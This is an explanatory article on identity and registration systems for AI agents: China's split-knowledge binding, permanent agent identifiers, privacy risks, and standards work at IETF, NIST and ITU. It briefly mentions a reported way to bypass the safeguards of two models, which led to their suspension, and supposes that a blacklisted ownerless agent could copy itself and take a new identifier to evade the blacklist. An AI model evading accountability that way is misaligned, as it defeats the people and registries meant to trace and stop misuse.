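| A registration platform for agents | Three government bodies, in guidelines issued in May 2026 | An idea to explore |
| Identity codes for agents | The national standards authority, in documents released in June 2026 | Guidance, with a plan to make the code standards mandatory |
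| A register that hides owners from businesses | The State Information Center and other state bodies | Built and in internal testing before a launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026 |

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that China's cyberspace regulator, planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued the May guidelines. According to an unofficial translation by the blog AppSec Adventures (2026), the guidelines call on officials to "explore" a platform where people could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed and whether it has compliance certificates. In another translation, by the newsletter Sinocism, they also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

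China's identity codes are further along. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies that follow Chinese standards, describes the seven documents of GB/Z 185-2026, two of which cover identity. The documents are only guidance for now, and the standards authority wants pilot organisations to test them before it makes the identity-code standards mandatory. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may then need a Chinese identifier.

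*AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an explanation from the industry ministry (MIIT), describes how agents are registered. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a code and issues credentials, which the provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke. Two agents have to authenticate each other before they interact.

The ministry says each code belongs to exactly one agent, but this is hard to ensure because a copy of a registered agent would have the same code and credentials.

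### Dividing the name from the agent

The third arrangement tries to let the state trace an agent's owner without revealing the owner to any business. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, call the method *split-knowledge binding*, because one state body knows the person and another knows the agent. The researchers are insiders, since He runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the system, and the others work for state bodies involved in it. They wrote the paper before the system launched and report no results from real use.

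Suppose a traveller in China registers a booking agent that runs on their own computer:

1. The traveller opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), which sends them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service checks who they are, partly with a face scan.
2. The ministry tells SIC that the person is real and supplies a reference number, say 5830. SIC doesn't receive the name. Any other organisation would get a different number for the same traveller.
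3. SIC gives the traveller a DID. The traveller can use it for any number of agents without another face scan.
4. The traveller installs a connector program from SIC and registers the agent's public key. SIC signs a credential linking that key to the traveller's DID. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent contacts a hotel that requires accountability, it produces a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it. The proof doesn't include the name, the DID or 5830. The hotel keeps the proof.
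6. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, then order the ministry to reveal whose number it is.

The identity system gives each party only part of the information:

| | Traveller's name | Reference number 5830 | Agent's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Yes | Yes | No |
| SIC | No | Yes | Yes |
| CNNIC | No | No | Yes |
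| Hotel | No | No | Yes |

Only the reference number connects the name to the agent, and only the ministry and SIC have it. A hacker who stole the records of one of them would have only half of the connection. Even if the hotel shared everything it knew with CNNIC, or even with the ministry, their identity records would not reveal a name.

He and colleagues state that collusion between the ministry and SIC would defeat the design, as would an authority that could compel both. Both bodies belong to the same state, and only law and procedure restrain them, since no technical control would block an improper request. Each can log its own half of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to see who was identified and why. The system doesn't notify the person identified.

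Businesses may also learn the traveller's name in other ways. A hotel, for example, usually asks for it. Because the agent's address is the same everywhere, a hotel, an airline and a clinic could combine their records of it, and a single booking in the traveller's name would then show whose the other records are.

A cryptographic version could split the power to trace among $n$ organisations, so that any $k$ of them have to cooperate. An improper trace then needs $k$ dishonest organisations, while a lawful trace fails if this many refuse or are unavailable:

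$$n - k + 1$$

With seven organisations and a threshold of four, it would take four colluding to abuse the system and four refusing to block a trace. The Chinese design works roughly like a threshold of two out of two, so two parties can collude and either one can block a trace. He and colleagues concede that the cryptographic version would resist abuse better, but object that it would require rebuilding the national identity service and that the state would probably appoint the organisations anyway. If all seven answered to the same government, the larger number would help much less.

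The design also has drawbacks for honest people and for victims of misuse. Someone whose face the scanner fails to recognise can't register. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents at once if an authorised government agency asks, and the right of appeal is unsettled. A fraudster can pay somebody else to pass the face scan once and then register any number of agents under that person's identity. A traveller who loses $400 to one of these agents can't find out who owns it unless they persuade a legal authority to start a trace.

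He and colleagues say registration is voluntary under current law, but it won't feel voluntary if most hotels and banks demand it. They argue that such a system is appropriate only if businesses threaten people's privacy more than the state does and courts actually restrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions. This leaves open the most important question about their system, since they acknowledge that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both bodies.

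### A permanent number for every agent

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes permanent identifiers for agents, modeled on Social Security numbers. These would reveal more to businesses than the Chinese design, which would show only that an agent belonged to somebody. Ball thinks human users will need unique identifiers too. If his agent ordered a product, everyone involved in the transaction should be able to see that the agent was his.

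He would make an exception for speech. People should still be able to have anonymous social media accounts, and a website could check that an account belongs to a real human without learning who that person is. He would not allow anonymity for someone renting large amounts of computing power or ordering synthetic DNA.

Sorting activities this way makes sense because an anonymous post and an anonymous order for DNA carry very different risks. The sorting is harder to apply when an agent does the speaking. A whistleblower might use an agent to write a post, rent a small server and publish it. The post is speech, but renting the server is a transaction, so under Ball's rule the hosting company would learn whose agent it was. Protecting the whistleblower would require hiding the owner for small purchases as well, or at least limiting who could look up the number.

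An agent with no human owner would get its own identifier, so that others could recognise it, trade with it or blacklist it. The comparison with a Social Security number is weakest for these agents, because a government can connect a child's number to a birth record, while a self-sovereign agent has no such record and may be able to copy itself in minutes. Someone would have to decide whether each copy needed a new number. A blacklisted agent could try to use a new number to evade the blacklist, but if copies shared a number, an honest copy would be blamed for what a dishonest one did.

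The identifier could instead belong to a whole model family, as in Ball's idea of a collective penalty. Identifying individual agents is fairer, but it needs hosts or registrars that can tell a new agent from an old one using a new identity. The split-knowledge system avoids this difficulty by requiring a legal owner, which excludes agents without owners.

He doesn't claim to know who should build any of this. He expects a system led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, but he thinks the government would have to be a partner. The builder might be a company or non-profit that doesn't exist yet. That organisation would control a list that people and agents would need for much of their economic life, so its rules for appeals would matter as much as its technology.

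### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

Identifying an agent can unintentionally expose the person it works for. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions to the agent show what the person wants and why, while an ordinary search history might show only that they had visited some airlines' websites.

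Removing the name may not help much. Suppose an airline has 10 million customers, one in 1,000 has a particular condition, and one in 10,000 is flying to a particular city on a particular morning. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of customers who match both is:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 1$$

The request alone could therefore identify the traveller to anyone with the right records. A permanent agent number would make this worse by linking the flight to every other task the agent had done.

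Flanagan suggests first asking why a service wants to identify an agent. Deciding who should pay after a mistake may require a name, but deciding whether an agent has permission to book a room may not. A website may not need to identify anyone just to offer agents a simpler page. For a room booking, the hotel could receive proof that someone authorised a payment of up to £300, while the record of that person's identity stayed sealed unless there was a dispute.

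One alternative is to let users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026), an informal policy paper, proposes that Europe build on its digital identity wallets, which work this way for people. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, proposes a dedicated EU identity system for agents, arguing that one is needed because the EU's current rules assume that only humans and organisations take part in digital life.

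Wallets have privacy problems of their own. He and colleagues point out that EU law forbids issuers from tracking people's use of their credentials without permission, but that the credential formats in the current wallet design repeat the same signature each time. An issuer that saw the signature in a hotel's records could use it to identify the customer. They are defending a rival model, but their criticism is specific enough for engineers to test. They also object that users who can choose to disclose nothing can avoid accountability.

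### What the Fable 5 suspension shows

A US government order covered only foreign nationals' use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone in June 2026. According to Biometric Update, the order followed concern about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards, and the shutdown lasted 18 days.

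With a working identity system, the American customers could have kept their access by presenting a credential that proved citizenship without revealing their names. Foreign nationals, including those who live and work in the United States, would still have lost access.

The same system would have made the order much easier to carry out. A government that interrupts a service for its own citizens will get complaints from them, and so has a reason to restore it soon. If it could exclude only foreigners, most of the people affected would have no vote. Nobody knows how the June order would have gone in that case, but governments would probably issue such orders more often if they caused less trouble at home.

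If a nationality check wrongly rejected 1% of 10 million eligible customers, it would shut out 100,000 people, who would need somewhere to appeal. Biometric Update notes that the suspension also raised questions about the government's evidence and how anyone could review it. Better identity checks wouldn't answer those questions.

Agents would also make the check easier to evade, because an American could pass it and then let an agent take jobs from foreign clients. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to know who was behind every request in the delegation chain, the kind of tracking that worries Flanagan. A nationality check at login is more modest, but it wouldn't enforce the order against agents that work for others.

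### Who is writing the rules now

Much of the technical work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Flanagan describes three discussions at IETF 127, its meeting in San Francisco. Two involved established working groups, one on OAuth and the other, WIMSE, on identities for software that runs across several systems. In a joint session, the groups discussed how OAuth's identifiers can fail to distinguish clearly between a program and one running copy of it. A service dealing with a subagent may need to determine whether it has identified the program or the running copy.

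The third discussion, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to form a working group. AUDIT therefore has no standard yet.

Many documents with official-looking names have even less standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after about six months unless its authors renew it. *Agent Digital Identity Requirements* (Yao and Liu, 2025) is an individual draft with an expiry date of 2 January 2026. *Agent Identity Management* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another individual draft, expired in May 2026 without becoming a standard.

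Biometric Update reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, has asked industry how to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. The consultation doesn't oblige anyone to identify an agent. Reusing existing standards would probably be quicker than inventing new ones, but it would also carry over OAuth's problems with copies and subagents.

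The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for humans and agents in July with the backing of 54 governments. The group contributes to a committee on security standards, whose projects on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year. At the committee's June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or are otherwise its clients. Poorer countries therefore have a say in the technical rules, even if few have companies that build the most advanced models.

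Standards bodies can specify what a credential contains, but governments decide who must have one and what happens to those without one. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build political support before a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The December meeting is a discussion and won't itself create binding rules for agents.

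Other proposals are more ambitious. In September, 22 leaders signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China didn't sign. Singapore then proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, suggesting the ITU as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification.

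A convention would still have to settle whether countries must accept one another's checks and whether an international body could enforce anything itself. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse to trace agents' owners for countries that lack such courts, which would divide the agent economy between the two groups. Countries have not yet agreed to recognize one another's agent identities, so a hotel in Paris has no obligation to accept an agent registered in Beijing.
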